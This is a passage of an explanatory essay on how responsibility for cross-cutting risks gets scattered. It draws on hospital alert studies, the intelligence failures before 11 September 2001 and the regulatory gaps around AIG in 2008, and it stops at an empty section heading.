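# Warnings without an owner: how responsibility for shared risks is scattered, and who would act on a warning about frontier AI

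## What does it mean for a risk to have an owner?

A risk has an owner when a particular person or body is responsible for dealing with it. Inside one organisation, assigning an owner is mostly a matter of management. A hospital decides which doctor follows up a test, and a company decides which director looks after fire safety. It is harder to assign an owner to a risk that crosses the boundaries of agencies, firms or countries, because several bodies may each know something about the risk and have some power over it, while none is responsible for all of it. Investigators and scholars have offered this explanation for the failure to prevent the attacks of 11 September 2001, the financial crisis of 2008 and the Grenfell Tower fire in London in 2017. The question of ownership now arises for frontier AI systems (the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time and the products that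 firms build on them), because one firm may train a model, another may test it, and others may supply the computers or put the model to use.

The people who study the problem come from intelligence analysis, medicine, public administration and corporate risk management, and they do not share a vocabulary. In *The Warning Renaissance*, a monograph for the US National Intelligence University, Proctor (2024) found little agreement even among American intelligence agencies on how to define a warning.

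### Warnings and owners

A warning is information that a specific harm is possible or likely, reaching someone before the harm occurs. Proctor defines it more narrowly, as an explicit communication, meant to persuade, which intelligence services must get to decision-makers with the authority and responsibility to act. That describes a warning that works. The broader definition also covers messages that reached only people who could do nothing about them, which are the main concern here. It still excludes signs of trouble that nobody has communicated. The political scientists Meyer and Otto (2016), in *How to warn*, argue for a clearer line between such signs and actual warnings. A crack in a wall is a sign, and it leads to a warning when someone tells someone else that the wall may fall.

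A cross-cutting risk is one whose causes, signs or remedies lie within the remits of several bodies. An owner of a risk or a warning is a person or body with the duty to receive warnings about the risk, the authority to act on them, the means to act, and the obligation to answer for the result.

A risk can lack an owner even when all four parts of ownership exist, because different bodies may hold them. Suppose a hillside above a railway line begins to slip. The county's geology office runs the telephone line for reporting landslips, so it has the duty to receive warnings. Only the railway company may stop the trains. The highways department has the diggers and crew to drain the slope, but they may not work on railway land without permission. The council leader will have to explain any accident to the voters. One morning a walker rings the geology office about a fresh crack, and a clerk logs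 the call, which is all the office's rules require.

A body that has only a duty to receive warnings can do little except forward them, while one that has only the authority to act can truthfully say afterwards that nobody told it. When several bodies each do a little but none does enough, the public faces what philosophers call the problem of many hands, the difficulty of holding anyone answerable for an outcome to which many people contributed.

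Professional risk managers use a shorter definition. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is a federation of national standards bodies. ISO's *Risk management* (2021), the final draft of a vocabulary for the field, defines a risk owner as a "person or entity with the accountability and authority to manage risk". This definition covers two of the four parts, accountability and authority. So do the accompanying guidelines, ISO's *Risk management* (2018), usually called ISO 31000, which have a separate clause on top management allocating staff, skills and other resources. Neither definition includes a duty to receive warnings.

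HM Treasury's *The Orange Book* (2004), the British government's handbook, came closer to requiring that owners receive news of their risks, because it made them responsible for monitoring. Departments were to give every identified risk an owner with the responsibility and authority to ensure that somebody managed and monitored it over time, though somebody else might take the action itself. The current edition, *The Orange Book Management of Risk*, updated in June 2025, has no entry for "risk owner" among its definitions. It assigns ownership to the "first line", the managers whose activities create or control the risk.

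A larger difference is scope. ISO wrote both its texts for risks that an organisation faces, and the guidelines assume there is a top management that can name the owner. No top management has authority over both the county and the railway. *The Orange Book Management of Risk* mentions risks that cross organisational boundaries and calls for collaboration on them, but its specific provisions for them mostly concern assurance, meaning checks on how well others are managing. It also commits government to placing responsibility with whoever can best control a risk to the public. That rule is sensible for two departments of one government, but it helps much less when the remedy depends on a foreign state, or on a company that no minister can instruct.

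### From noticing to checking

A warning that does any good passes through seven steps, and a missing owner does different damage at each.

| Step | What happens | The effect of a missing owner |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Someone sees a sign of danger | Often slight, since whoever is nearest can notice |
| Passing on | That person tells someone else | The sender has no obvious address |
| Receiving | The message reaches a reader | The reader has no duty to do anything with it |
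| Assessing | Someone judges how likely and how bad the harm is | Nobody has reason to spend time on it or ask for more |
| Deciding | Someone with authority chooses a response | Discussion continues, and no one can end it |
| Acting | Someone with the means carries out the decision | Money and staff stay on tasks that have owners |
| Checking | Someone confirms that the action took place | Nobody learns that an earlier step failed |

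The damage is usually worst at the stages of receiving, deciding and checking. This is easier to see in a hospital than in a great disaster, because the hospital's computers record where each message went. In *Improving follow-up of abnormal cancer screens using electronic health records*, Singh, Wilson and colleagues (2009) studied unanswered test results at a veterans' hospital in Houston. The test detects hidden blood in the stool, a possible sign of bowel cancer, and a positive result should lead a doctor to consider a colonoscopy. Patients often sent in their sample cards without any electronic order from a doctor. The laboratory's technicians could not easily tell who had asked for the test, so they entered a member of the laboratory staff as the ordering clinician. The software should then have copied the alert to the patient's own doctor, but a wrong setting prevented this, and for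 about a third of positive results the alert went only to someone in the laboratory.

The laboratory had noticed the danger and the software had passed on the warning, but the person who received it was not treating the patient and did not know that the doctor was unaware of it. The researchers never established when the error was introduced. They found it by reviewing results that no doctor had followed up and asking the doctors why, which is what the checking step is for.

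Even when a message reaches the right person, its receipt is a poor guide to whether anyone acts on it. Singh, Thomas and colleagues followed 1,196 alerts about abnormal scans at the same hospital (*Timely Follow-Up of Abnormal Diagnostic Imaging Test Results in an Outpatient Setting*). Clinicians had left 18.1% of them unopened after two weeks. Timely follow-up was missing for 7.3% of the opened alerts and 9.7% of the unopened ones, a difference that chance could explain. An organisation that counts only opened messages could therefore overlook patients still waiting for follow-up.

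### Gaps, overlaps and fragments

There is a gap when nobody has the task. *Assessment of Health Information Technology–Related Outpatient Diagnostic Delays*, a study of delayed diagnoses in the US veterans' health system, includes a clear example in which biopsy results went to a clinician on maternity leave and no one had arranged for a colleague to cover.

In an overlap, several people or bodies have the same task, and each relies on the others to do it. In the scan study, 8.7% of the 607 alerts sent to two clinicians lacked timely follow-up, compared with 6.6% of the 589 sent to one. That difference is too small to rule out chance. After adjusting for other factors, Singh and colleagues estimated that the odds of a missed follow-up were about twice as high with two recipients, with a 95% confidence interval from just above 1 to about 3.5. A response from either recipient counted as follow-up,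 so if two clinicians had each missed 6.6% of alerts independently, both would have missed the same alert only about 0.4% of the time.

The researchers suggest that each clinician assumed the other was dealing with it, and seven of those they telephoned said, unprompted, that the follow-up was somebody else's job. This evidence is only suggestive, because the software sent a second alert when a trainee, a specialist or a stand-in had ordered the test. The cases with two alerts therefore differed from the rest, and a statistical adjustment may not remove all of that difference. Still, the comparison is some evidence against assuming that a second recipient adds protection without any drawback.

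A gap in responsibility and an overlap look the same from outside, because nobody acts in either case. To tell them apart, we need to know what the rules required and what people believed. *Communicating blood test results in primary care*, a systematic review, drew on nine studies that dealt with responsibility for test results. It found that clinicians, other staff and patients were unclear or disagreed about who had to follow up the results. Such confusion can leave a result with two nominal owners or with none.

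A fragment is a piece of a warning that looks harmless alone. Suppose that, on the hillside, the geology office has its report of a crack, a train driver has told the railway company about a leaning signal post, and the highways department has a blocked drain on its repair list. Each is a routine job, but together they mean that the slope is full of water and moving. The most common account of the American agencies before 11 September 2001 is that they held fragments of this kind. In *The Orange Book Management of Risk*, the British government cautions that risks which seem insignificant on their own can interact to cause great damage, and suggests that departments ask how they identify such "domino" risks. The old Treasury rule, that every risk should have an owner once somebody has identified it, doesn't help with fragments, because the crack, the post and the drain already have owners.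 Nobody in the county has both the duty to collect the pieces and the right to see them.

A warning that has an owner can still lead to no action. The owner may consider it and not believe it. Meyer, De Franco and Otto (2019), in *Conflict Warnings as Persuasion Attempts*, treat as a question about persuasion why foreign-policy makers accept some warnings of war but ignore, disbelieve or fail to act on others. Or the owner may believe the warning and accept the risk, because the remedy costs too much or does harm of its own. That is a legitimate choice. *The Orange Book Management of Risk* lists retaining a risk "by informed decision" among its options, and the ISO guidelines allow an organisation to do nothing further.

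Written records usually show which of these cases applies. Under both sets of guidance, organisations should record the outcome when they evaluate a risk. A file with a name, a date and a reason for doing nothing suggests that someone accepted the risk or disbelieved the warning, while one with only acknowledgements and forwarding notes suggests that the risk had no owner. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A disbelieved warning needs better evidence or a more credible messenger, and a knowingly accepted risk calls for an argument about the consequences and who bears them, so naming an owner would meet neither need. The cases sometimes overlap, as when an owner disbelieves a warning because the rest of the evidence is held in another building.

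### Hindsight, and what would count as evidence

After a disaster, people often claim that leaders disregarded good warnings, as many have said of the Rwandan genocide. Christoph Meyer of King's College London grew curious about how common these claims are, and wondered whether they exaggerate the quality of the warnings and underestimate how hard it was to know whom to believe, according to the college's *When and why are warnings about violent conflict heeded?* (2019). The resulting research challenges the habit of blaming unreceptive leaders and a lack of political will.

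The scan study shows how the illusion works because it also counts the cases that went well, which inquiries into disasters almost never do. Out of 123,638 scans and other images, 1,196 produced alerts, and 92 of those had no timely follow-up. Eleven of the 92 led to a new diagnosis of cancer. An inquiry that began with those eleven patients would find an alert without timely follow-up in every file, and the failure would look glaring. It would miss the 1,104 alerts that clinicians handled in time under the same rules, and the 81 without timely follow-up that did not lead to a new cancer diagnosis.

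Ownership failures are especially prone to this distortion. After the slope has collapsed, anyone can see that the crack, the post and the drain were connected, and who should have been told about them. Before the collapse, they were three items among thousands, which could combine in more ways than any office could examine. Every division of work also creates boundaries, and a large accident will nearly always cross one, so an investigator who looks for a boundary to blame will find one.

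Evidence that responsibility was scattered is therefore not enough to show that a missing owner changed the outcome. Documents from before the event should contain a warning specific enough to act on and show where it went. The rules of the time should show that no body had a duty to deal with the warning, or that several did and each could reasonably leave it to the others. A workable remedy must have existed while there was still time to use it. The most persuasive evidence is a comparison of closely similar cases in which the same kind of warning had an owner in some and not in others.

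The Houston screening study comes close to such a comparison. Before the repair, 29.9% of the 117 alerts that had gone only to the laboratory lacked follow-up within 30 days. In late November 2008 the hospital corrected the setting so that these alerts also reached the patient's own doctor. The figure fell at once to 5.4%, or 3 of 55 alerts, and stayed low for the four months that the researchers tracked. The rate for alerts that had never depended on the faulty setting hardly changed, at 4.5% before and 6.6% after, so a general improvement in the hospital is an unlikely explanation. The repair added a second recipient, which went with worse results in the scan study, but here the added recipient was the only one responsible for treating the patient.

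The study covered one hospital, and the numbers after the repair are small. The doctors already had the duty, authority and means to act, so the study measures what happens when an existing owner starts to receive warnings, which is easier than creating an owner where none exists. Singh and colleagues also found no patient in the study whose cancer diagnosis came late, so they measured a gain in action taken, and any harm avoided can only be inferred.

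Nobody can rerun a disaster to see whether having an owner would have made a difference. The closest evidence is a body elsewhere that had a clear duty to act on much the same warning and did so, or letters from the time in which officials wrote that the matter belonged to someone else. It also helps to know how the most likely owner treated similar warnings that did reach it. If it read them and set them aside, giving it responsibility for the risk would probably have changed little.

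## Why did no one act on the whole of the evidence before 11 September 2001?

On 11 September 2001 nineteen members of al-Qaeda, Usama Bin Ladin's terrorist organisation, hijacked four American airliners and killed almost 3,000 people. Officers of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), which gathers intelligence abroad, had known for twenty months that one of the nineteen, Khalid al Mihdhar, held an American visa. Eighteen months before the attacks, they had also received a report that another, Nawaf al Hazmi, had flown to Los Angeles. Both men helped hijack the aircraft that hit the Pentagon.

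The records of this case are unusually full. The 9/11 Commission, the national inquiry into the attacks, reviewed more than 2.5 million pages of documents and interviewed more than 1,200 people. Its account traces individual messages from one official to the next.

### From Kuala Lumpur to Los Angeles

In late 1999 the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, learned that several suspected terrorists were about to meet in Kuala Lumpur. Its analysts had three first names: Khalid, Nawaf and Salem. NSA's database held enough to identify Nawaf as Nawaf al Hazmi, and the State Department had a record of his American visa. According to the 9/11 Commission's staff statement *Three 9/11 Hijackers*, nobody checked either source. NSA's staff saw their agency as a service to others, such as the CIA, and waited for a request. CIA headquarters searched its own files, found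 nothing, and made no request. Each agency could regard identifying the men as the other's job.

Mihdhar was easier to follow. As he travelled from Yemen, officials obtained a photocopy of his passport showing his American visa. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) handled terrorism inside the United States, so it needed to know. On 5 January 2000 an FBI officer on assignment to the CIA's Counterterrorist Center drafted a message to the FBI about the travel. Nobody sent it, apparently because it was in the wrong format or needed editing, according to the CIA Office of Inspector General's *OIG Report on CIA Accountability With Respect to the 9/11 Attacks* (2005). The same day, another officer at the Center sent a cable telling CIA colleagues that the FBI already had the information. The inspector general could not establish whether the FBI had it, and found no sign that anyone at the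 Center had checked. The FBI's leaders did hear about the Malaysian operation in a regular briefing that week, and were promised that the CIA would tell them if anything in it concerned the FBI.

On 8 January three of the men, including Mihdhar and Hazmi, flew to Bangkok. The request to watch for them arrived after they had landed, and they disappeared into the city. CIA officers in Bangkok reported on 13 January that the men had been lost. The next day the head of the CIA's al-Qaeda unit told his superiors that officials were still tracking them, but the staff of the 9/11 Commission found no evidence that anybody was. The visa made the United States a likely destination, but no one was clearly responsible for covering the routes the men might take. On 15 January Mihdhar and Hazmi flew to Los Angeles.

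In early March, the CIA received a cable from Bangkok about Hazmi's flight. Several people in the al-Qaeda unit opened it, but the desk officer who had worked on the case had moved to other work and was no longer responsible for it, much as the biopsy results in the American veterans' hospitals went to a clinician on leave. CIA stations and headquarters units were also supposed to report suspected terrorists to the State Department for its watchlist, TIPOFF, and the Counterterrorist Center had reminded them to do so as recently as December. None of them reported Mihdhar or Hazmi, who settled in San Diego.

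### The trail reopens

A second chance came from the investigation of the USS Cole, a warship that al-Qaeda had bombed in Yemen in October 2000, killing 17 sailors. In January 2001 an informant shared by the FBI and CIA said he was 90% certain that a photograph from Kuala Lumpur showed Khallad, who had helped direct the bombing. Mihdhar had therefore met one of the people responsible for the attack. The FBI agent working with the informant did not find out, because he did not speak the informant's languages, his CIA colleague usually did not translate during their short meetings, and the CIA recorded the identification in internal reports that he could not access. *The System Was Blinking Red*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's final report, describes the two officers as friends, so hostility between the agencies is a poor explanation. Nobody at the CIA resumed the search for Mihdhar, who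 had gone back to Yemen, or for Hazmi, who was still in the United States.

In May a CIA official assigned to the FBI, whom the 9/11 Commission calls "John", reread the old cables with a colleague at the CIA, including the reports of the visa and the Los Angeles flight. John concluded that something bad was going on, but he was thinking about Malaysia and did not mention the American connection to his FBI counterpart. His colleague did nothing further.

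On 11 June an FBI analyst, "Jane", and a CIA analyst, "Dave", met the agents on the Cole case in New York and showed them photographs taken in Kuala Lumpur. The agents asked why the men in the photographs had been followed. Jane had read NSA reports about the gathering there but believed she could not pass them on, because they carried a restriction on sharing with criminal investigators. Dave knew about Mihdhar's visa and Hazmi's flight, but nobody asked him what he knew and he did not volunteer it. He later said he had no authority to answer FBI questions about CIA information. Jane said she had assumed he would speak up if he had the answers. Two days after the meeting Mihdhar received a new visa, and on 4 July he landed in New York.

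The search began because John asked an FBI analyst at the CIA, "Mary", to go through the Malaysian material in her free time. She found the visa on 24 July and the report of Hazmi's flight on 21 August. Immigration officials confirmed the next day that Mihdhar had entered the country in July, and by 24 August both men were on the watchlist. Jane took responsibility for the search inside the United States, the first time anyone had clearly taken on the next step. Her request went to the FBI's New York office on 28 August, labelled "Routine", which allowed 30 days for a response. The office gave it to a single agent who had never handled a counterterrorism lead, and he sent an inquiry to Los Angeles on 11 September.

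### The wall

The New York agents who knew most about al-Qaeda were keen to join the search, but Jane told them they could not. Her reason was "the wall", the FBI's name for the separation between intelligence work and criminal investigation.

The separation grew out of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA), under which a special court approves surveillance of foreign powers and their agents. Courts interpreted the Act to mean that the "primary purpose" of a search had to be foreign intelligence, so that prosecutors could not use it to avoid the ordinary warrant rules. In July 1995 Attorney General Janet Reno issued procedures for passing intelligence from the FBI to criminal prosecutors. The 9/11 Commission's *Counterterrorism Evolves* explains that these procedures regulated how officials shared the information but also required them to share it. The procedures did not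 regulate conversations between FBI agents.

In practice the separation became much stricter. The Justice Department office that presented warrant applications to the court made itself the only channel for passing information to the prosecutors, and threatened to stop presenting the FBI's applications if it could not control what was passed on. The FBI's deputy director told agents that too much sharing could damage their careers. Agents came to believe that they could not share anything obtained under FISA with criminal investigators, and eventually that they could not share any intelligence with them. Reviews in 1999, 2000 and 2001 each found that officials were routinely ignoring the intent of the procedures, but officials continued to do so.

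When an agent on the Cole case asked to help find Mihdhar, Jane told him he could not take part because he was a criminal investigator, and she thought he should destroy his copy of her request. He asked for a legal opinion. She told him that the FBI's lawyers agreed with her, and he replied angrily that "someday someone will die". Jane had misunderstood the rules. The criminal investigation of the Cole bombing already gave grounds to look for Mihdhar, and the NSA had approved sharing its information with the agent.

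The wall kept the most experienced agents out of the search in August, but it does not explain why the CIA failed to tell the FBI about the visa in January 2000. Even on the strictest reading of the rules, FBI intelligence agents could have received that news.

### Phoenix and Minneapolis

Two other warnings reached FBI headquarters that summer. Kenneth Williams, an agent in Phoenix, wrote the first, a memo, on 10 July, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of Intelligence Information* (2005). He suspected that Bin Ladin was sending students to American flight schools, and he recommended that the FBI list the schools, contact them, discuss the theory with other intelligence agencies and seek visa information on applicants. The managers of the two headquarters units to which he addressed the memo did not see it until after the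 attacks. Williams was mainly worried about bombs on aircraft, and the 9/11 Commission doubted that prompt action on his memo would have uncovered the plot.

In mid-August FBI agents in Minneapolis began investigating Zacarias Moussaoui, a French citizen who knew little about flying but wanted to learn to take off and land a Boeing 747. Immigration officers arrested him for overstaying his visa. The agents suspected that he was planning a hijacking, and they wanted to search his laptop, but FBI headquarters thought the evidence linking him to a foreign power was too weak for a FISA warrant. On 23 August the CIA's director, George Tenet, heard about the case in a briefing titled "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly". Tenet regarded it as the FBI's case and did not discuss it with anyone at the FBI or the White House. The 9/11 Commission found no evidence that the FBI's acting director or its head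 of counterterrorism heard about Moussaoui before the attacks.

On the day of Tenet's briefing, Jane was drafting her request to find Mihdhar. Anyone with all three files would have read about a theory involving flight schools, an apparent extremist from a flight school, and two al-Qaeda associates who had entered the country. Meanwhile, senior officials were receiving more threat reports, and more severe ones, than ever before.

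But it was nobody's job to read the three files together. The Counterterrorist Center came closest, because it had taken over responsibility for warning of terrorist attacks and its stated mission included coordinating the intelligence agencies' work on terrorism. However, the FBI alone was responsible for collecting intelligence on terrorism within the United States. Stephen Hadley, the deputy national security adviser, told the 9/11 Commission that he and Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, had not thought it their job to coordinate domestic agencies. They saw this as the job of Richard Clarke, the counterterrorism coordinator, and the group he chaired. Clarke and his staff could not see internal CIA or FBI material unless those agencies distributed it.

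### Sharing as a symptom

The 9/11 Commission's *Foresight—and Hindsight* lists ten "operational opportunities" from January 2000 to August 2001. Seven concern Mihdhar, Hazmi and the people they met in Kuala Lumpur. One is about Moussaoui and another is about Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, the planner of the attacks. The last is the failure to connect Mihdhar, Hazmi and Moussaoui with the threat reports of that summer. Six entries name only the CIA, two name only the FBI, and two name both.

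Many of the entries describe information that somebody did not pass on, and much of the public debate after the attacks was about information sharing. The 9/11 Commission's *How to Do It?* treats the failure to share information as a symptom. It concludes that in each example "no one was firmly in charge of managing the case" and able to draw intelligence from any part of the government, assign tasks, track progress and take obstacles to someone who could remove them. It compares the agencies to hospital specialists who each order tests and prescribe drugs, with no attending physician to make them work as a team.

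The best evidence for this diagnosis is that information often reached people who could have used it. The CIA Office of Inspector General found that between January and March 2000, some 50 to 60 people, including managers, analysts and officers on rotation from NSA and the FBI, read at least one of six CIA cables about the men's travel. Sending the cables to more people would not by itself have made clear who should act next. The inspector general blamed unclear responsibilities, but also excessive workload and poor management of the watchlisting programme. An officer with too many cables to read could have missed these even if clearly responsible for acting on them.

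The managers' own accounts also suggest that no one was clearly in charge. James Pavitt, who ran the CIA's operations, said that everyone involved was responsible, with officers in the field taking the lead. The head of the al-Qaeda unit did not think it was his job to direct what should be done, and was unsure whether he could order NSA to search its database. The staff of the 9/11 Commission observed that a list of everyone who might have acted "tends to expand to everyone", which in effect meant no one. The managers were speaking to an inquiry after the attacks and had reason to describe their duties narrowly. But the same confusion had followed a December 1998 memo in which Tenet declared war on al-Qaeda and asked that no resources be spared. NSA's director believed the memo applied only to the CIA, while CIA officials thought it was meant for the other agencies.

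### Objections to the diagnosis

Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge who reviewed the Commission's report in 2004, thought its narrative supported a different conclusion. He argued that it is extremely difficult to take effective action against a kind of attack that has not happened before, and that hindsight makes the clues look connected. The political scientist Richard Betts had maintained since the 1970s that intelligence failures are inevitable. Warnings are usually ambiguous, and leaders often have good reasons to doubt them. If analysts become quicker to warn, they will raise more false alarms, and officials will learn to ignore them.

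A good deal in the record supports Posner and Betts. Clarke testified that terrorist warnings numbered in the tens of thousands, and probably the hundreds of thousands. Officials were especially worried about the Fourth of July in 2001, which passed without incident. Most of the summer's specific reports concerned targets abroad. Analysts at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the regulator of civil aviation, had considered a suicide hijacking in 1999 and judged it unlikely, because dead hijackers could not bargain for the release of prisoners. Posner and Betts are persuasive about the Phoenix memo, whose author had a different danger in mind, and about the general threat reports.

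These arguments are less persuasive about Mihdhar and Hazmi. The staff of the 9/11 Commission acknowledged the problem of hindsight and answered it with facts from the time. In the weeks around the new year of 2000, al-Qaeda was the government's top national security concern, and analysts considered the sources behind the lead on the two men among the best they had. The CIA's instructions already called for watchlisting suspected terrorists. Officials could see that the FBI should know about a suspected al-Qaeda operative with an American visa without foreseeing that aircraft would be used as missiles. Even if intelligence failures are inevitable over the long run, it does not follow that this one was.

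Amy Zegart, also a political scientist, accepts that the agencies missed real opportunities, but argues in *Spying Blind* (2007) that they did so because the CIA and FBI had failed to adapt when the Cold War ended. Their habits and incentives favoured old ways of working, and neither presidents nor Congress pushed through the reforms that might have changed them. The FBI's history fits her account. In 1998 it made national and economic security, including counterterrorism, its top priority, yet in 2000 it still had twice as many agents working on drugs as on terrorism. Its head of counterterrorism told the 9/11 Commission that he wished he had had 500 analysts looking at threat information about Bin Ladin instead of two. On this view, putting someone in charge of the Mihdhar case would have helped only if that person could also get people to work on it.

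The handling of Khalid Sheikh Mohammed shows that assigning responsibility to one unit can even do harm. The CIA gave responsibility for him to a branch that tracked down fugitives. Reports in 2000 and 2001 then suggested that he was a senior al-Qaeda figure, and one indicated that he was sending people to the United States. The branch's task was to catch him, and no unit was assigned to work out what the new reports meant. The CIA Office of Inspector General found that this arrangement had kept the agency's other al-Qaeda experts from contributing effectively.

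Some information was withheld deliberately. Dave chose to say nothing in New York, and FBI headquarters told the Minneapolis agents that they could not give the FAA their full report on Moussaoui. In both cases people cited limits on what they were allowed to share. A more serious allegation comes from Mark Rossini, a retired FBI agent, who says that the CIA blocked the unsent message about Mihdhar's visa, according to the San Diego Reader's *9/11 could have been stopped in San Diego*. He is "200 percent" confident that sending it would have stopped the attacks. That certainty goes far beyond the evidence, but the official explanation about format and editing is also tentative. If he is right that the message was blocked, someone with control over the information decided in January 2000 not to share it. An owner inside the CIA might have made the same decision, but one with an independent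 right to read the cables could have learned of the visa anyway.

### What a case owner could have changed

Suppose one official had taken charge of the case in late December 1999, with the power to call on NSA, the CIA, the State Department and the FBI. The 9/11 Commission imagined such a role when it proposed a National Counterterrorism Center. The official could have asked NSA to search its database and the State Department to check the name it found. That check would have revealed Hazmi's visa as well as Mihdhar's. Bangkok could have received an alert before the men landed, and border officers and the FBI could have watched for them in the United States. All of this was possible with the information and methods of the time.

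The 9/11 Commission thought that watchlisting Nawaf al-Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar would probably not have prevented the attacks by itself, because neither man was a pilot and al-Qaeda had coped when other operatives failed to enter the country. Following them offered a better chance of stopping the plot, because Hani Hanjour, who would fly the plane into the Pentagon, joined Hazmi in December 2000, and the two later met other hijackers in Virginia. But surveillance would have had to last many months, and the FBI might have lost the men.

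In August 2001 an owner could have marked the search for Mihdhar and Hazmi as urgent, corrected the legal mistake and brought in the agents from the Cole case. Both men were using their real names. The 9/11 Commission believed that a larger and very different search might have found them, with some luck, and that the authorities could have held them for immigration violations or as witnesses in the Cole case. Detaining them could have derailed the plan. There was a real chance of this, though nobody can put a figure on it. The CIA Office of Inspector General found no "silver bullet" that would have let the agencies predict or prevent the attacks.

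A case owner might not have connected the three files either. The person looking for Mihdhar had no obvious reason to read a memo about flight schools in Arizona. Connecting them required someone responsible for the danger of attacks using aircraft inside the United States, and the 9/11 Commission found that nobody in the government was doing that job.

The same gap weakened the one protective step officials completed. The watchlisting of 24 August did not affect domestic flights, because the FAA kept a separate no-fly list of 12 names. The longtime head of the FAA's security division testified that he first heard of the State Department's list of some 60,000 names at a 9/11 Commission hearing in 2004. On the morning of the attacks, a computer system selected Mihdhar for extra security measures, and an airline employee selected Hazmi. According to the Commission, the only consequence was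 that the airline held their checked bags until they had boarded.

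## Why did no regulator own the danger to the financial system before 2008?

In 2007 and 2008 American house prices fell, securities built from home loans lost much of their value, and banks around the world stopped trusting one another to repay. The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September 2008. The next day the Federal Reserve Bank of New York (the New York Fed), a regional arm of the US central bank, lent $85 billion to the insurer American International Group (AIG) to keep it from failing too.

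Much of the evidence of danger was public, unlike the cables about Mihdhar and Hazmi. Finance also had plenty of supervisors, but most were responsible for keeping particular firms sound. Systemic risk, the risk that the whole system fails, is a different problem, because firms that each look safe can be dangerous together.

### Ten prudent banks

Suppose ten banks each own £100 million of assets, half of it in the same kind of mortgage bond. Each has £11 million of capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses, and has borrowed the rest. The rules require capital of at least a tenth of assets, so all ten pass. If the bonds then lose 4% of their value, each bank loses £2 million and is left with £9 million of capital and £98 million of assets. That much capital supports only £90 million of assets, so each bank sells £8 million of bonds and repays some of its debt.

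One bank could do this without moving the price much. But all ten sell in the same week, buyers are scarce, and the price drops another 5%. Each bank loses another £2 million on the £40 million of bonds it still holds. Its capital is now £7 million, enough for £70 million of assets, but it has £88 million. It must sell another £18 million, more than twice as much as the first time, even though the homeowners whose mortgages back the bonds may all still be paying.

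A supervisor of any one of these banks would see a firm that obeyed the rules and reacted sensibly to a loss. The danger comes from all ten banks owning the same bonds, and only someone who looks at all ten banks can see it. That person would also need the power to make banks hold more capital in good times, when each bank could fairly argue that it was already safe.

### AIG and its supervisors

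AIG had over $1 trillion in assets and did business in more than 130 countries. Its trouble came mainly from a small unit called AIG Financial Products, which sold credit default swaps. The seller of a credit default swap collects regular fees and promises to pay the buyer if a bond or loan defaults. AIG also promised to give buyers cash as collateral if the insured securities lost value or its own credit rating fell, so it could run out of cash long before any borrower defaulted.

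According to ThinkAdvisor's *Crisis 2008 Democrats vs Republicans* (2011), the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created in 2009, reported that AIG had $79 billion of derivatives exposure to mortgage-related securities and that the government had committed more than $180 billion to rescuing the company. The Congressional Oversight Panel (2010), which reviewed the bailouts, traced the losses of AIG's derivatives unit to 125 of its roughly 44,000 contracts. AIG had set aside no capital for the swaps it sold and had hedged very little of the risk.

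Supervision of the group followed its legal structure.

| Supervisor | Part of AIG | The task as the supervisor understood it |
|---|---|---|
| State insurance departments | American insurance companies | Keep each insurer able to pay its policyholders |
| Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) | The holding company and a small savings bank | Protect the savings bank and its depositors |
| Securities and Exchange Commission | Several investment and brokerage subsidiaries | Oversee those subsidiaries, but not the parent or Financial Products |
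| European regulators | Banque AIG, a French subsidiary of Financial Products | Oversee its European business |

New York's insurance department was the main regulator of 10 of AIG's 71 American insurers. When asked what reserves AIG Financial Products had to hold, if any, Eric Dinallo, who ran the department from 2007 to 2009, could not say because New York did not regulate it (Dinallo (2010), *Testimony to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission*). The department had helped to create this gap in regulation. In 2000 someone asked it whether a swap counted as insurance if the buyer could collect without suffering a loss. The department said no, and the market took the answer to cover all swaps. In the same year, two years after federal agencies had quarrelled over derivatives, Congress barred federal and state authorities from regulating most of them.

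The OTS supervised the holding company because AIG had opened a savings bank, or "thrift", in 2000. A decade later that bank had $1.1 billion in assets, about a thousandth of what the whole group had owned. Finn (2010), an OTS regional director, gave the agency's account in *Statement of Michael E. Finn*. He said the law was designed mainly to protect the thrift, and that the OTS had never had authority over systemic risk or aspired to it.

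Other evidence suggests that the OTS was more involved. It had sought to persuade the European Union that it could supervise the entire group, and it told European officials that AIG and its subsidiaries were under its consolidated supervision. Finn replied that the EU's acceptance gave the agency no new powers. But its examiners did go into Financial Products, and in early 2007 they advised the company to reconsider its models because the market for subprime mortgages, which go to riskier borrowers, was getting worse. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *September 2008* recounts that in July 2007 they judged the risk in the swaps too small to measure and postponed a closer look, saying they lacked the time and staff. A week later Goldman Sachs made its first demand for collateral. The OTS began its in-depth review in September 2008 and finished it after the rescue.

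John Reich, a former director of the OTS, compared the agency's position to "a gnat on an elephant" and said he was never sure what authority it had over AIG's Financial Products unit. The Congressional Oversight Panel found that the OTS "had the power and the duty" to make AIG curb its risks, but also that the agency had no authority over the swap business itself. These two findings are consistent if the OTS could have restrained the parent company, whose guarantee made the swaps saleable. In that case, the OTS did own the danger at AIG in a limited sense, because it had a duty to act and some authority, but it lacked the means.

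Even a much better OTS would have focused on AIG's own safety, while the danger to everyone else was spread across the books of AIG's customers. European banks had bought about $307 billion of its swaps, which let them hold less capital against their loans. A supervisor in Paris or Frankfurt would have seen loans protected by a highly rated insurer. The OTS, a savings-bank regulator in Washington, was responsible for judging whether AIG could pay all its customers at once.

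The New York Fed began to form a full picture of AIG's risks in the last weeks before the rescue. On 11 August 2008, two of its staff met the OTS's AIG team. Three days later, in an email to colleagues titled *AIG*, Kevin Coffey (2008) called this a "long sought" introductory meeting. The OTS was confident that AIG could raise money whenever it needed to, and had not yet read the latest statements on the company from two rating agencies. Coffey soon wrote a memo listing six reasons to worry, including the collateral AIG would have to post if it were downgraded. The memo was specific and largely right, but it came about a month before the rescue, when only expensive remedies were left.

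### The part of AIG that had an owner

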